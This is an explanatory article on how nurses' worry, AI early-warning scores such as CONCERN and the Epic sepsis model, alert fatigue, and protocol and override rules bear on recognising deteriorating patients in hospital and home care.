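The surgical patient's early warning score was only 3, but his nurse was already worried because he was silent and hadn't touched his tea. In some hospitals, worry alone is enough reason for a nurse to call a rapid response team, which treats ward patients who are getting worse.

*Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviews 18 studies from general wards to identify what prompts this worry. It sorts the 37 signs it found into ten groups. Four groups cover changes in breathing, circulation, temperature and mental state, which overlap with vital signs. The others include agitation, pain, stalled recovery, a patient who feels unwell, and a nurse's conviction that something is wrong even though she can't say what.

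Seven of the 18 studies reported that nurses worried before vital signs worsened. This evidence is weak because most of it is retrospective. A nurse is likely to remember worrying about a patient who later collapsed, and to forget worrying about one who did not. To find out how often nurses are right to worry, researchers would have to record the worry before anyone knew the outcome, and Douw and colleagues call for such a study.

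Later work has not settled the question. In *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,634 rapid response calls at a private Brazilian hospital. Nurses made 27% of the calls because of worry alone. Of the patients in those calls, 40% went to intensive care, compared with 50% when abnormal vital signs alone prompted the call. Worry may have brought help sooner, as Gentil and colleagues suggest, but these patients may also have been less ill to begin with.

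The treatment patients received is better evidence that the nurses were right to call. Of the patients nurses called about from worry alone, 77% received drugs, about the same as for calls based on vital signs alone (75%). Six hours before the call, the average score on an older early warning system was low in both groups. However, the study includes only worries that led to a call.

### From a nurse's worry to a coloured score

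CONCERN stands for "Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs" (registered nurses). Two nurse researchers, Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University and Kenrick Cato of the University of Pennsylvania, lead the project. According to Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, one of the project's early studies found that patients who died had 6 to 10 more vital signs recorded over 48 hours than survivors, and about one more optional comment.

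Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, explain which traces of worry the software uses. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021), in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, describe what the team sees. For the surgical patient, the system would work like this:

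1. The nurse acts on her worry. She counts his breathing at 2 a.m., outside the usual round, and adds a comment beside the reading. She may also give an as-needed drug or hold back a scheduled one.
2. The software counts these actions and notes their timing. It uses the fact that she measured his breathing at an unusual hour, and ignores whether the result was 16 or 22. It also searches her notes for topics such as abdominal pain, an abnormal mental state or general concern.
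3. A statistical model, developed from 217,166 earlier hospital stays, uses the pattern to estimate his risk of deteriorating in the next 24 hours.
4. Every hour, the software updates a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. An asterisk marks a recent change. Anyone on the team can double-click the icon to see what contributed to the score and how it has changed over 72 hours.

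Counting nurses' actions can reveal a problem that the readings don't show. If a nurse keeps increasing a patient's oxygen supply, the patient's oxygen level may stay normal while their lungs get worse. Nurses often point this out to the doctor in a comment beside the reading, and CONCERN counts these comments.

Yellow means the patient is at increased risk but not yet showing signs of active deterioration. Rossetti and colleagues expect this colour to matter most, because the team usually knows about a patient whose icon is red. They also write that the nurse is already aware of the risk. CONCERN therefore mainly informs her colleagues, such as a surgeon who covers several wards and seldom opens her comments.

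The project team often says that CONCERN detects deterioration 42 hours earlier than other systems. This figure comes from a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the score if the patient has an event a given number of hours later ÷ probability of the score if he does not

A red CONCERN score was about as informative 48 hours before an event as a high National Early Warning Score was 6 hours before one. This does not mean that each patient's CONCERN score turned red 42 hours before the other score rose. The events also included rapid response calls and transfers to intensive care, which a worried nurse can help bring about. To some extent, then, the model was predicting that worried nurses would get help, so death is a better outcome to test it against.

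### The trial

The trial appeared in Nature Medicine on 2 April 2025, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. An earlier version, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues' *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024), gives the counts. The researchers randomly assigned 74 units in four hospitals in the north-eastern United States to show the score or continue with usual care. Each hospital took part for a year between October 2020 and October 2022. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays and excluded patients in palliative care or with do-not-resuscitate orders.

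| Outcome | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Reported effect after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 181 | 265 | 35.6% lower risk |
| Average length of stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 11.2% shorter |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unanticipated transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 24.9% higher risk |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 | 128 | No significant difference |

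There were 5.5 deaths per 1,000 stays with CONCERN and 9.5 with usual care. NEJM Journal Watch equates this to one death avoided for every 250 patients. The reduction in length of stay is probably smaller than reported, because both the averages and the adjusted ratio of 0.914 imply stays about 8.6% shorter.

The usual-care group included more intensive care units (12, compared with 9), and its patients had slightly more long-term illness. Adjusting for both differences hardly changed the result for deaths.

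### Why more patients went to intensive care

CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*, an account from a co-author's university, attributes the additional transfers to staff recognising deterioration while intensive care could still help. But some of the transfers may have been unnecessary, and we can't tell from the total how many patients were rescued and how many would have recovered on the ward.

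How the trial counted events complicates this further. In each group, the deaths, cardiac arrests, sepsis cases, transfers and live discharges add up to the number of stays, so each stay counts only once, under the first of these events. A patient who went to intensive care and died there a week later counts as a transfer, not a death. If CONCERN led to earlier transfers to intensive care, it would have reduced the recorded deaths even if some of those patients died anyway.

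A rough calculation from the adjusted ratios suggests that, without CONCERN, the 33,024 stays would have included about 281 deaths (181 ÷ 0.644) and 404 transfers (505 ÷ 1.249). CONCERN was therefore associated with about 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers. If a quarter of those 100 additional transfer patients later died, about 25 of the avoided deaths would only have happened later, in a different unit. The benefit would disappear only if nearly all 100 died, which is very unlikely.

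A follow-up analysis is somewhat reassuring. *Influence of the CONCERN Early Warning System on Unanticipated ICU Transfers* examined 1,013 hospital stays from the trial that included such a transfer. Columbia University reports that patients transferred from CONCERN units died less often in hospital than those transferred from usual-care units. But if CONCERN led staff to transfer patients who were less ill, mortality among transferred patients would fall even if the system saved no additional lives. A count of all deaths in each group, including those after a transfer, would be more convincing.

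In either case, a hospital needs enough beds for the additional patients. Liu, a clinician commenting on the trial, advises hospitals to increase their intensive care capacity before introducing such a system.

### What the trial cannot show about nurses' reasoning

The trial measured what happened to patients, but did not record what nurses noticed, what they thought was wrong or whether the score changed their minds. Doctors may have come sooner because they saw a yellow icon, in which case the nurses' judgement may have stayed the same while doctors took it more seriously. Alternatively, nurses may have looked again at patients they had considered stable. The number of deaths could be the same in both cases, but only in the second would the tool have led nurses to revise their own judgement.

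Before the trial, 17 nurses and 6 physicians tried a prototype on simulated cases. According to Rossetti and colleagues' summary of the feedback, participants thought it would improve critical thinking and help them decide which patients to see first. Some feared it would make staff rely more on the computer and spend less time with patients. These are opinions about a prototype, and the participants' reasoning may not have changed as they expected.

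CONCERN probably affects the nurse whose worry raised the score differently from the colleague who takes over at 7 a.m. and finds a yellow icon. The first nurse has her own reasons for worrying. Her colleague can open the details and learn that someone commented on the patient's breathing several times, but to find out why, she has to read the comments, ask the night nurse or examine the patient.

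CONCERN also infers a nurse's worry without asking her to put it into words. The Dutch Early Nurse Worry Indicator Score relies on nurses recording their own worry, and Rossetti and colleagues object that such scores add to nurses' paperwork. This is a fair objection on a busy ward, but recording her worry could also make a nurse examine her own judgement, as in the experiments where people judged first. A tool could combine both approaches by asking the nurse to explain her worry only when her behaviour has changed, with a prompt such as "You have checked his breathing four times since midnight. What concerns you?" Her answer would give the doctor a reason to come and give the nurse an explanation to test. The trial did not include a prompt like this.

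### When the record no longer reflects worry

CONCERN's model learned from records made between 2015 and 2019, before nurses could see the score. Seeing it may change how they chart. Suppose a hospital decides that every patient with a yellow icon needs observations every two hours. The extra entries could resemble those a worried nurse would make and keep the icon yellow. A nurse who sees green may skip a check, which leaves fewer entries and keeps the icon green. Rossetti and colleagues acknowledge in their trial plan that staff might overlook patients with a green icon. Their remedy was to train staff to treat the score as one aid among several, which is close to telling them to stay critical.

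Nurses could also write comments to change the score. A nurse who can't persuade a doctor to come might add three comments to turn the icon yellow. If she is worried about the patient, the system is working, because it gives her a way to be heard. But if many nurses do this to get a quicker response, doctors will soon pay little attention to a yellow icon.

**Automated records** also weaken the signal. Another of the project's studies found that hospital nurses entered about one data point a minute, so hospitals have good reason to automate some of this work. But if a monitor files a 2 a.m. reading automatically, the reading no longer shows that a nurse chose to take it. Software that drafts nurses' notes would raise the same problem, since a phrase such as "abdominal pain" might come from a template.

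Rossetti and colleagues expect nurses with automatic monitors to write more comments instead, and plan to adapt the model. The effect seems hard to predict, however. *The Effect of Continuous Versus Periodic Vital Sign Monitoring on Disease Severity* reports that nurses filed more additional sets of vital signs after a hospital introduced continuous monitoring on surgical and internal medicine wards. Patients who later needed intensive care were no more or less ill on arrival than before. The new equipment could therefore have changed a score like CONCERN's even if nurses were as worried as before.

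**Thin staffing** can make a worried nurse look unconcerned in her charting. A nurse who has time to count a surgical patient's breathing again at 2 a.m. when she has five patients may be just as worried when she has nine, but unable to get to him, or may record the reading hours later. CONCERN uses 12 hours of entries for each hourly score, so it can include late entries but not checks that nobody made. Rossetti and colleagues point out that CONCERN improved outcomes even though staffing was poor during the trial. This is encouraging, but they don't break down their results by staffing level, and a good average could conceal failures on the worst-staffed nights.

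A simple safeguard would be to show a grey icon instead of a green one when a patient has few recent entries. CONCERN already uses grey for patients without enough history to score. The nurse in charge could then see that the software lacked information about the patient and send someone to check.

The score also depends on the nurses' skill. It can't reflect a concern that no nurse had, and it can't always distinguish an expert's checks from an anxious beginner's repeated measurements. But the basic pattern isn't limited to the trial's hospitals, as a later study found that charting patterns also predicted deterioration in records from 208 American hospitals. Columbia University calls this validation independent, although Rossetti and Cato were among its authors.

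### Does adding a nurse's prediction improve a model?

CONCERN uses nurses' behaviour as data. A hospital could instead ask nurses for a prediction and combine it with a model's. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the emergency departments of six New York hospitals. Over two months, 574 triage nurses recorded whether they expected each patient to be admitted, and the researchers compared their answers with a model's predictions for 46,912 visits.

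The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and identified 64.8% of the patients who were admitted. At the setting used for the main comparison, the model was right 85.4% of the time and identified 70.8%. Combining the nurses' answers with the model's did not help. At a stricter setting, the model was right 86.7% of the time alone and 86.2% of the time when the nurse's answer counted as a vote.

These accuracy figures make both the nurses and the model look better than they were. The results imply that about 20% of the patients were admitted, so predicting "no" for every patient would have been about 80% accurate. The share of admitted patients that each correctly identified is more informative, and the model did better on that measure too.

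The model in this comparison already used nurses' judgement, so the result does not show that their judgement is worthless to a model. Its data included the nurses' triage notes and the urgency level recorded at triage, which was one of its strongest single predictors. A yes-or-no answer from the same nurse probably added little new information, and it left out how sure she was. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cameron and colleagues in which nurses did worse than a scoring tool overall but better when they were confident.

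Triage also differs from watching a patient on a ward. A triage nurse meets a patient briefly and has no earlier impression of him, whereas the surgical patient's nurse knew he had joked the day before. Nurses are more likely to improve a model's prediction if the hospital asks them for information the model lacks, such as how certain they are and what has changed since yesterday.

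## Do alerts, workload and hospital rules leave nurses room to disagree?

To catch and act on something the software has missed, such as a hard abdomen, a nurse needs time to examine the patient and permission to depart from the software's advice. False alerts take up her time, and under some hospitals' rules she may not depart from the advice. Even a good tool produces many false alerts, mainly because most of the patients it checks don't have the condition it is looking for.

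### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a hospital runs an early warning system on 1,000 patients, and 2% of them will deteriorate. The system has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 16 of the 20 patients who deteriorate and misses four. It has a specificity of 90%, so it correctly stays silent for 90% of the other 980 patients and flags the remaining 98. In total it fires 114 times and is right 16 times, or 14% of the time:

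share of alerts that are right = true alerts ÷ all alerts = (0.80 × 20) ÷ (0.80 × 20 + 0.10 × 980) = 16 ÷ 114 = 14%

These alerts are still informative. A flagged patient's risk is 14%, compared with 2% for the average patient and about 0.5% for an unflagged patient. But nurses get six false alerts for every true one.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly or less carefully after many false alerts. Even hardworking nurses can develop it. A nurse who dismissed every alert unread would be right 86% of the time. With eight new patients each shift, she would get about one alert per shift and a true one roughly every eighth shift, so she could dismiss alerts for a week or more before one mattered. Even then, the patient might not deteriorate until a colleague had taken over.

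If each alert takes five minutes to check, the 114 alerts take nine and a half hours of nursing time, or about 36 minutes for each deteriorating patient found. That is a reasonable use of time for the hospital as a whole, but it takes nurses away from their other patients. The surgical patient has stopped talking, and nobody notices because his nurse is checking a false alert two rooms away.

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, describes this problem in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. He estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser replies that it tests its monitoring tools rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams. Mitchell's figure is one nurse's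 impression, but even if half of his alerts are false, that is a far smaller share than in the example.

A hospital can reduce false alerts by raising the score at which the system fires, but it will then miss more patients. With invented figures for a higher threshold, the trade looks like this:

| Result for 1,000 patients | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
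| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| Deteriorating patients flagged, out of 20 | 16 | 12 |
| False alerts | 98 | 29 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 14% | 29% |

Four more patients deteriorate without an alert, and nurses get 69 fewer false alerts. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well nurses notice deterioration on their own and how many of the original alerts they had stopped reading.

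### A widely used sepsis model

The best-known example is a sepsis model from Epic, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that the model had an area under the curve of 0.63, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

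Epic's own studies put the figure between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined independent results covering 922,754 patients or hospital stays and got 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results ranged across validations from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

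Epic has since updated the software these results describe. The first version used the same fixed weights everywhere. In November 2022 Epic released a second version, which learns from local patients' records, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. A 2026 study of 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found areas under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92.

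That is a large improvement, but the same study found that most alerts were still false and that the alert burden was high. The area under the curve can be high even when most alerts are false, because it compares a patient who has sepsis with one who does not and doesn't account for how rare sepsis is. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients and silence some alerts. Nurses who learned to dismiss the first version may also need a reason to pay attention to the second.

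### Do surveillance systems reduce deaths?

Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, reviewed 28 randomised trials of systems that monitor patients outside intensive care for deterioration. They compared three kinds with standard care: alerts from fixed rules, alerts from predictive models, and sensors that monitor vital signs continuously. Six trials were similar enough to combine their results on deaths, and six to combine their results on transfers to intensive care. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer events than with standard care, and the brackets show the range of plausible values.

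| Kind of system | Odds ratio for death | Odds ratio for transfer to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.91 (0.35 to 2.30) | 1.20 (0.56 to 2.59) |
| Predictive model | 1.22 (0.61 to 2.31) | 0.95 (0.58 to 1.52) |
| Continuous monitoring | 0.70 (0.36 to 1.29) | 0.70 (0.37 to 1.28) |

Every range includes both a substantial benefit and a substantial harm, and Yin and colleagues rate their confidence in all the comparisons as very low. The trials are too small to show whether these systems work. Those of continuous monitoring had about 11% of the data needed to detect a 20% fall in deaths. In one trial of a predictive display, staff preferred to move sicker patients into the beds where the display was on, which undermined the comparison.

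Yin and colleagues excluded CONCERN, the system that learns from nurses' charting, from these estimates because its trial included intensive care units. They also report the trial's corrected finding that hospital stays were about 4% shorter with CONCERN, a smaller reduction than first reported.

They suggest that an accurate model can fail to help patients if it does not change anyone's decision, if nobody is clearly responsible for responding, or if staff have already noticed the problem. Staff may have already noticed the problem at UC Davis Health in California, which began using a chest sensor called BioButton on a bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative, told Scientific American that its alerts were vague and that nurses noticed the sickest patients much faster. The hospital says it chose not to adopt the device after a pilot because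 the alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Nurses on that unit could disagree with the device because the hospital was still deciding whether to keep it.

### The nurse who refused to give fluids

Adam Hart, a nurse for 14 years at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, had to disagree during an emergency. According to Scientific American, he was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's software flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse, who was directing that shift, told Hart to take the patient to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as hospital protocol required.

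Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys could not remove extra fluid, so he warned that it might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give her the fluid anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is Hart's account of an event some years earlier, and the hospital would not comment on an individual case. The account doesn't show whether the woman had sepsis or what the fluids would have done. Even if the software was correct that she had sepsis, Hart was right to question the treatment.

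The conflict therefore arose after the software warned of sepsis. The hospital's protocol specified a treatment for that warning, and the charge nurse ordered Hart to follow it. A more accurate sepsis model might have made no difference for this patient, but a protocol exception for people on dialysis would have supported Hart.

### When should a rule be binding?

A hospital can attach very different rules to the same alert:

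| Rule | What a nurse who disagrees can do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| No required response | Dismiss the alert | She ignores a true alert |
| Examine the patient within 15 minutes | Decide after the examination | Other patients wait |
| Start treatment unless she records a reason not to | Record the reason and call a doctor | She complies because it is quicker |
| Start treatment | Refuse an order | The treatment harms an unusual patient |

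Which rule is best depends on what the alert triggers. Take the 114 alerts from the earlier example and suppose that they now warn of sepsis. If nurses may override the protocol, they correctly spare 49 of the 98 patients without sepsis but wrongly delay treatment for two of the 16 who have it. Letting nurses override is then better as long as delaying one necessary treatment is less than about 25 times as harmful as giving one unnecessary treatment:

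break-even ratio = unnecessary treatments avoided ÷ necessary treatments delayed = 49 ÷ 2 = 24.5

An unnecessary blood test does little harm, so delaying a needed one could easily be more than 25 times as harmful. The hospital can therefore reasonably require the test after every alert. Large volumes of fluid can themselves be dangerous for someone with failing kidneys, so the hospital should allow exceptions for fluids. The case for exceptions is stronger than the calculation suggests, because the calculation assumes that everyone with sepsis benefits from the standard treatment.

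National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses and union members in 2024 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Nurses call for pause on healthcare AI*). Of the nurses whose hospitals used automated predictions, 40% said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement (Advisory Board, 2024). The union was campaigning for a pause on AI at the time, and its members may not be typical of nurses.

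A nurse who cannot change a score may still be able to act against it. If she could edit the number, her colleagues would no longer know what the software had calculated. It would be more useful to show her assessment beside the score, for example "risk 4%; nurse very worried, abdomen hard", and let either one justify a call to the doctor.

### The case for a standard response

Employers and developers have good reasons for wanting all nurses to respond to an alert in the same way. Sepsis can kill quickly, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites studies that link each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. A protocol lets staff begin treatment before a doctor is free. It also protects patients from nurses' mistakes, because although one nurse may spot a dialysis catheter, another may put a septic patient's confusion down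 to age.

Rules can also give junior nurses authority. A newly qualified nurse who is nervous about calling a consultant at 3 a.m. can say that the protocol requires the call.

Under pressure, people also forget steps. In an article from University of California Health, Maranda Bradshaw, who manages emergency nurses at UC San Diego Health, compares a nurse's memory to a stack of plates that each new task disturbs, and says the software's prompts and checkpoints help her not to drop any. The University of California's version of the article describes a period when every emergency patient could face the full sepsis protocol, with its repeated fluids and checks. A model now helps staff identify low-risk patients who do not need the protocol, which has loosened a rule that was too broad.

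Software may also detect patterns that a busy nurse would miss. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, gives the example of a pulse that rises from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125 over six hours. A conventional alarm sounds only at 125, while a model could combine the earlier rise with a borderline fever and an old wound infection. But in an interview by Hagland (2026), *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, he also warns that tools developed without nurses may add to their work without solving a problem they have.

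These arguments support prompt assessment, reminders and the right to call for help more strongly than they support treatment without exceptions. Hart's objection would have caused very little delay if a doctor had been available to settle it, and the delay that matters is the time until the right treatment starts.

### What nurses say about working under these systems

In November 2026, the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry, published *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a long account of nurses' experiences. It opens with a fictional nurse, Susan, assembled from real nurses' stories. An alert from a remote "virtual nurse" interrupts her while she is checking one patient and sends her to another who might fall. She spends much of her night correcting AI summaries and orders. All week she has failed to find anyone who can override the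 scheduling software that put her on the shift.

Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors. They held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60, according to a Chinese news summary, 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026). All belonged to National Nurses United. Wells and Park acknowledge that a sample this small cannot show how common these experiences are.

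The union is also among the most outspoken critics of AI in hospitals, although Tech Policy Press notes that the union accepts AI could help its members. For the claim about responsibility, Wells and Park cite the union's 2024 survey and the Scientific American article, so their account adds less independent support than it seems to. It is useful for showing how tools can get in nurses' way, but not how often they do.

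One of the tools they examine in detail is Timpani, the scheduling software in Susan's story. It plans shifts at more than 130 hospitals of HCA Healthcare, the largest American hospital chain. Scheduling software affects whether a nurse has time to question advice about a particular patient and an experienced colleague to ask, although it gives no such advice itself. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse and union leader in Florida, described shifts on which she was the only experienced nurse in a team of five. The sickest patients had to wait while she helped the others with milder cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), a blog summary of reporting by Wired.

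HCA replies that nursing leaders make the final scheduling decisions, that the software saves managers a lot of time, and that the opinions of 16 union members cannot be used to measure how well it works. The last point is fair, but it is unclear whether nursing leaders can in practice change a schedule when a nurse tells them it is unsafe.

Nurses at Kaiser Permanente's call centres describe similar pressure. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), they said that monitoring software and AI put speed and savings before quality and safety. If an employer times a nurse's calls, it counts against her to ask the extra questions that might lead her to overrule a triage aid.

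### Who answers for the decision?

"Nurses must remain the accountable decision-makers for patient care," according to the American Nurses Association's *Artificial intelligence is changing nursing. Nurses must shape what comes next*. The association brought together experts from nursing practice, research, regulation and industry on 22 April 2026 and published their consensus report in May. The association's announcement lists risks including over-reliance, extra mental work from badly introduced tools, and unclear accountability and liability when AI influences care.

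According to *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Pennic, 2026), the report calls for nurses to have final authority in all care decisions and to understand how a tool produces its output. It also warns of an "accountability vacuum". Nobody has settled how to divide liability between the nurse, the hospital and the developer, so nurses could risk their licences over decisions influenced by software.

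Most nurses have less power than the term "final authority" suggests. Hart could refuse to give fluids, but he could not order dopamine. If the doctor had not overheard him, a woman with dangerously low blood pressure would have gone untreated until someone with more authority stepped in. Nurses need to be able to stop a treatment and get a quick decision from someone who can order a different one.

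The American Academy of Nursing similarly says in its 2026 position statement, *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, that AI should support nurses' judgement without supplanting it, that policies should promote nurses' autonomy, and that every tool used in a patient's care should explain its output clearly. National Nurses United goes further, claiming in a list of rights in its magazine that nurses have a right to override AI decisions within their scope of practice. None of these documents binds a hospital unless a law, a contract or the hospital's own policy adopts it.

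Until then, fear of blame may push nurses to comply with alerts. If Hart had given the fluids and the woman's lungs had filled, he could have pointed to the protocol and the charge nurse's order, although a nursing board might still have asked why he ignored the catheter. If he had withheld them and she had died of sepsis, he would have had to explain why he broke the protocol. A nurse who expects to be judged more harshly for overriding an alert than for following it has a reason to follow one she thinks is wrong.

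### What the law requires

American law focuses on the design of the software. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. Among other conditions, the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software that fails a condition as a device. It has treated urgency as a reason for regulation, since a professional in a hurry may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation. But the test concerns what the developer intends the software to do, so it does not cover a hospital's decision to give a nurse nine patients or a protocol that requires her to act on the result.

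The American Academy of Nursing describes federal regulation of AI as "deeply in flux". It notes that a 2024 federal rule requires health providers to make reasonable efforts to prevent discrimination caused by decision-support tools. But enforcement remains unclear, and many providers lack the expertise to check their systems for bias.

European law addresses the nurse's position more directly. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

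These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The later date will probably apply to many early warning systems, if they count as high-risk at all.

### Oversight without time or authority

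A hospital could satisfy much of this on paper by naming the nurse as the overseer and adding an override button. Advocate Health, an American hospital group, requires nurses to review and edit every AI-drafted note, which it calls "non-negotiable" in Fierce Healthcare's *AI won’t fix nurse burnout. Nurses will*. Such a rule ensures that a nurse approves each note, but whether she has checked it depends on how many notes are waiting.

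El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, make the same point about systems that carry out several steps towards a goal. Having a professional at the end of the process does not prove that the review was informed, timely or independent, or that the professional could have stopped the system. In 28 reports on these and related systems, they found no study of what happens after an AI error, such as who is accountable or how the error is corrected. Only two of the reports that met their full definition tested nurses and AI working together in live care. How well nurses' oversight works in practice is therefore largely unknown.

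Nurses may need many extra hours to object to false alerts. Suppose a protocol starts treatment unless the nurse objects, and objecting takes ten minutes longer than accepting because she has to examine the patient, reach a doctor and record her reasons. If 98 of 114 alerts are false, objecting to all 98 takes more than 16 extra hours. A hospital that provides no staff for those hours has in effect chosen to treat many of the 98 patients unnecessarily, even if it promises to respect nurses' judgement.

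Records of overrides can show whether nurses use their authority. Acceptance rates are usually a poor measure of how well people use a tool, but an extreme rate is informative when most alerts are false. If a hospital finds in its own data that about 14% of its sepsis alerts are correct, yet nurses start treatment after 95% of all alerts, the nurses are following the protocol instead of using their own judgment. The hospital should then find out whether they lack time, fear blame or believe the rules forbid them to object.

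Nurses also need the authority to disagree at night, when fewer senior staff are present. Hart's patient avoided the fluids because a doctor happened to be within earshot. A hospital could make such help reliable by having a nurse who objects to a treatment triggered by an alert call a named doctor, who must answer within a few minutes. While waiting, the nurse would start the steps that nobody disputes, such as blood tests and close observation.

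## What is different in long-term and home care?

A hospital can arrange for a doctor to answer within minutes when a nurse disagrees with an alert. A nurse on a home visit is often the only professional in the house and may not return for three days. Her decisions also unfold over weeks, depend on knowing the person, and often have no single correct answer. Few studies have tested decision-support tools in these settings, and most of their findings about nurses concern opinions of a tool rather than how nurses reason with it.

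### How the decisions differ

Suppose a woman of 84 with early dementia lives alone. A nurse visits twice a week, a care assistant helps her wash and dress every morning, and her daughter comes at weekends. Over three weeks the woman starts getting up several times a night and eats less. She could have a bladder infection, pain or low mood, or a new tablet could be making her need the toilet more often. The nurse can ask the doctor to move the tablet to the morning, then wait a week to see whether the woman gets up less often. The nurse has more time to reflect than a ward nurse, but the feedback is slow, and it is hard to interpret because other things may have changed in the same week.

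She also has less data. A ward that takes observations every four hours collects 84 sets in two weeks, while her visits produce four. *Decoding disparities*, a study of speech recognition in home healthcare, cites research that found up to half of the risk factors patients and nurses discuss are never recorded.

Much of the remaining evidence is known only to other people. The nursing assistant has seen the untouched sandwiches, and the daughter knows that her mother has always slept badly when she worries about money. Sucharitrak (2026) writes in *The Invisible Human-in-the-Loop* that nursing assistants in the United States provide up to 90% of direct care but have no authority to make clinical decisions. So one person often notices the signs and another interprets them. A tool that reports only to the nurse can bypass the person who knows most about the client's day.

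A harder question is whether the woman can go on living alone. She wants to stay at home, but her daughter is afraid she will fall. Experienced nurses could agree on all the facts and still disagree about what to do, because the answer depends on how much risk is acceptable so that she can stay, and above all on what she wants.

This makes over-reliance difficult to measure. The experiments in earlier sections counted how often people followed wrong advice, which requires knowing the right answer. Here, a researcher could only assess how the nurse reached her decision, for instance whether she asked the woman, looked for a treatable cause and considered an extra evening visit.

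Some tools support the discussion itself. *An Interactive Web Tool for Facilitating Shared Decision-Making in Dementia-Care Networks* (Span, Smits and colleagues, 2015) describes the DecideGuide, which lets the people around someone with dementia chat, record individual opinions on eight areas of life, and work through a decision together. If everyone records an opinion before the discussion, a daughter who fears a fall is less likely to settle the matter before her mother has spoken. The same reasoning supports having nurses make their own judgment before they see the AI's advice.

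### What Dutch care professionals expected

*AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Long-Term Care* (Lukkien, 2024) reports interviews with 24 professionals who care for older adults in the Netherlands. Thirteen were nurses, and the others were care coordinators, data specialists and staff who respond to alarms. The researchers described two imaginary dashboards that use data on things like sleep, movement, eating and medication from devices in clients' homes. The first only gathers the data in one place and marks it red, orange or green. The second also predicts events such as falls and recommends what to do.

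Participants saw a possible benefit and a matching risk in each of four areas:

| Area | What participants hoped for | What they feared |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting needs early | Data reveal a change between visits | False security, or treating ordinary old age as a problem |
| Choosing care | New ideas, and evidence for or against a first idea | Carers stop thinking for themselves and miss what is particular to the person |
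| Deciding together | Shared facts to discuss with the client and family | Relatives, staff and insurers use the data against one another |
| Workload | Less time spent sifting data | More alarms, and pressure to act on all of them |

One nurse said that her team often relies on a nurse's gut feeling about what is happening in a client's home, and that data could now show what is "really the case". Another asked whether she would still have the right to say she disagreed with the system's assessment of a client's situation.

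Some participants thought the tools would help inexperienced carers and temporary staff most, since they know the client least. The experiments on wrong advice suggest that these carers would also be the least likely to notice a mistake in the tool's advice.

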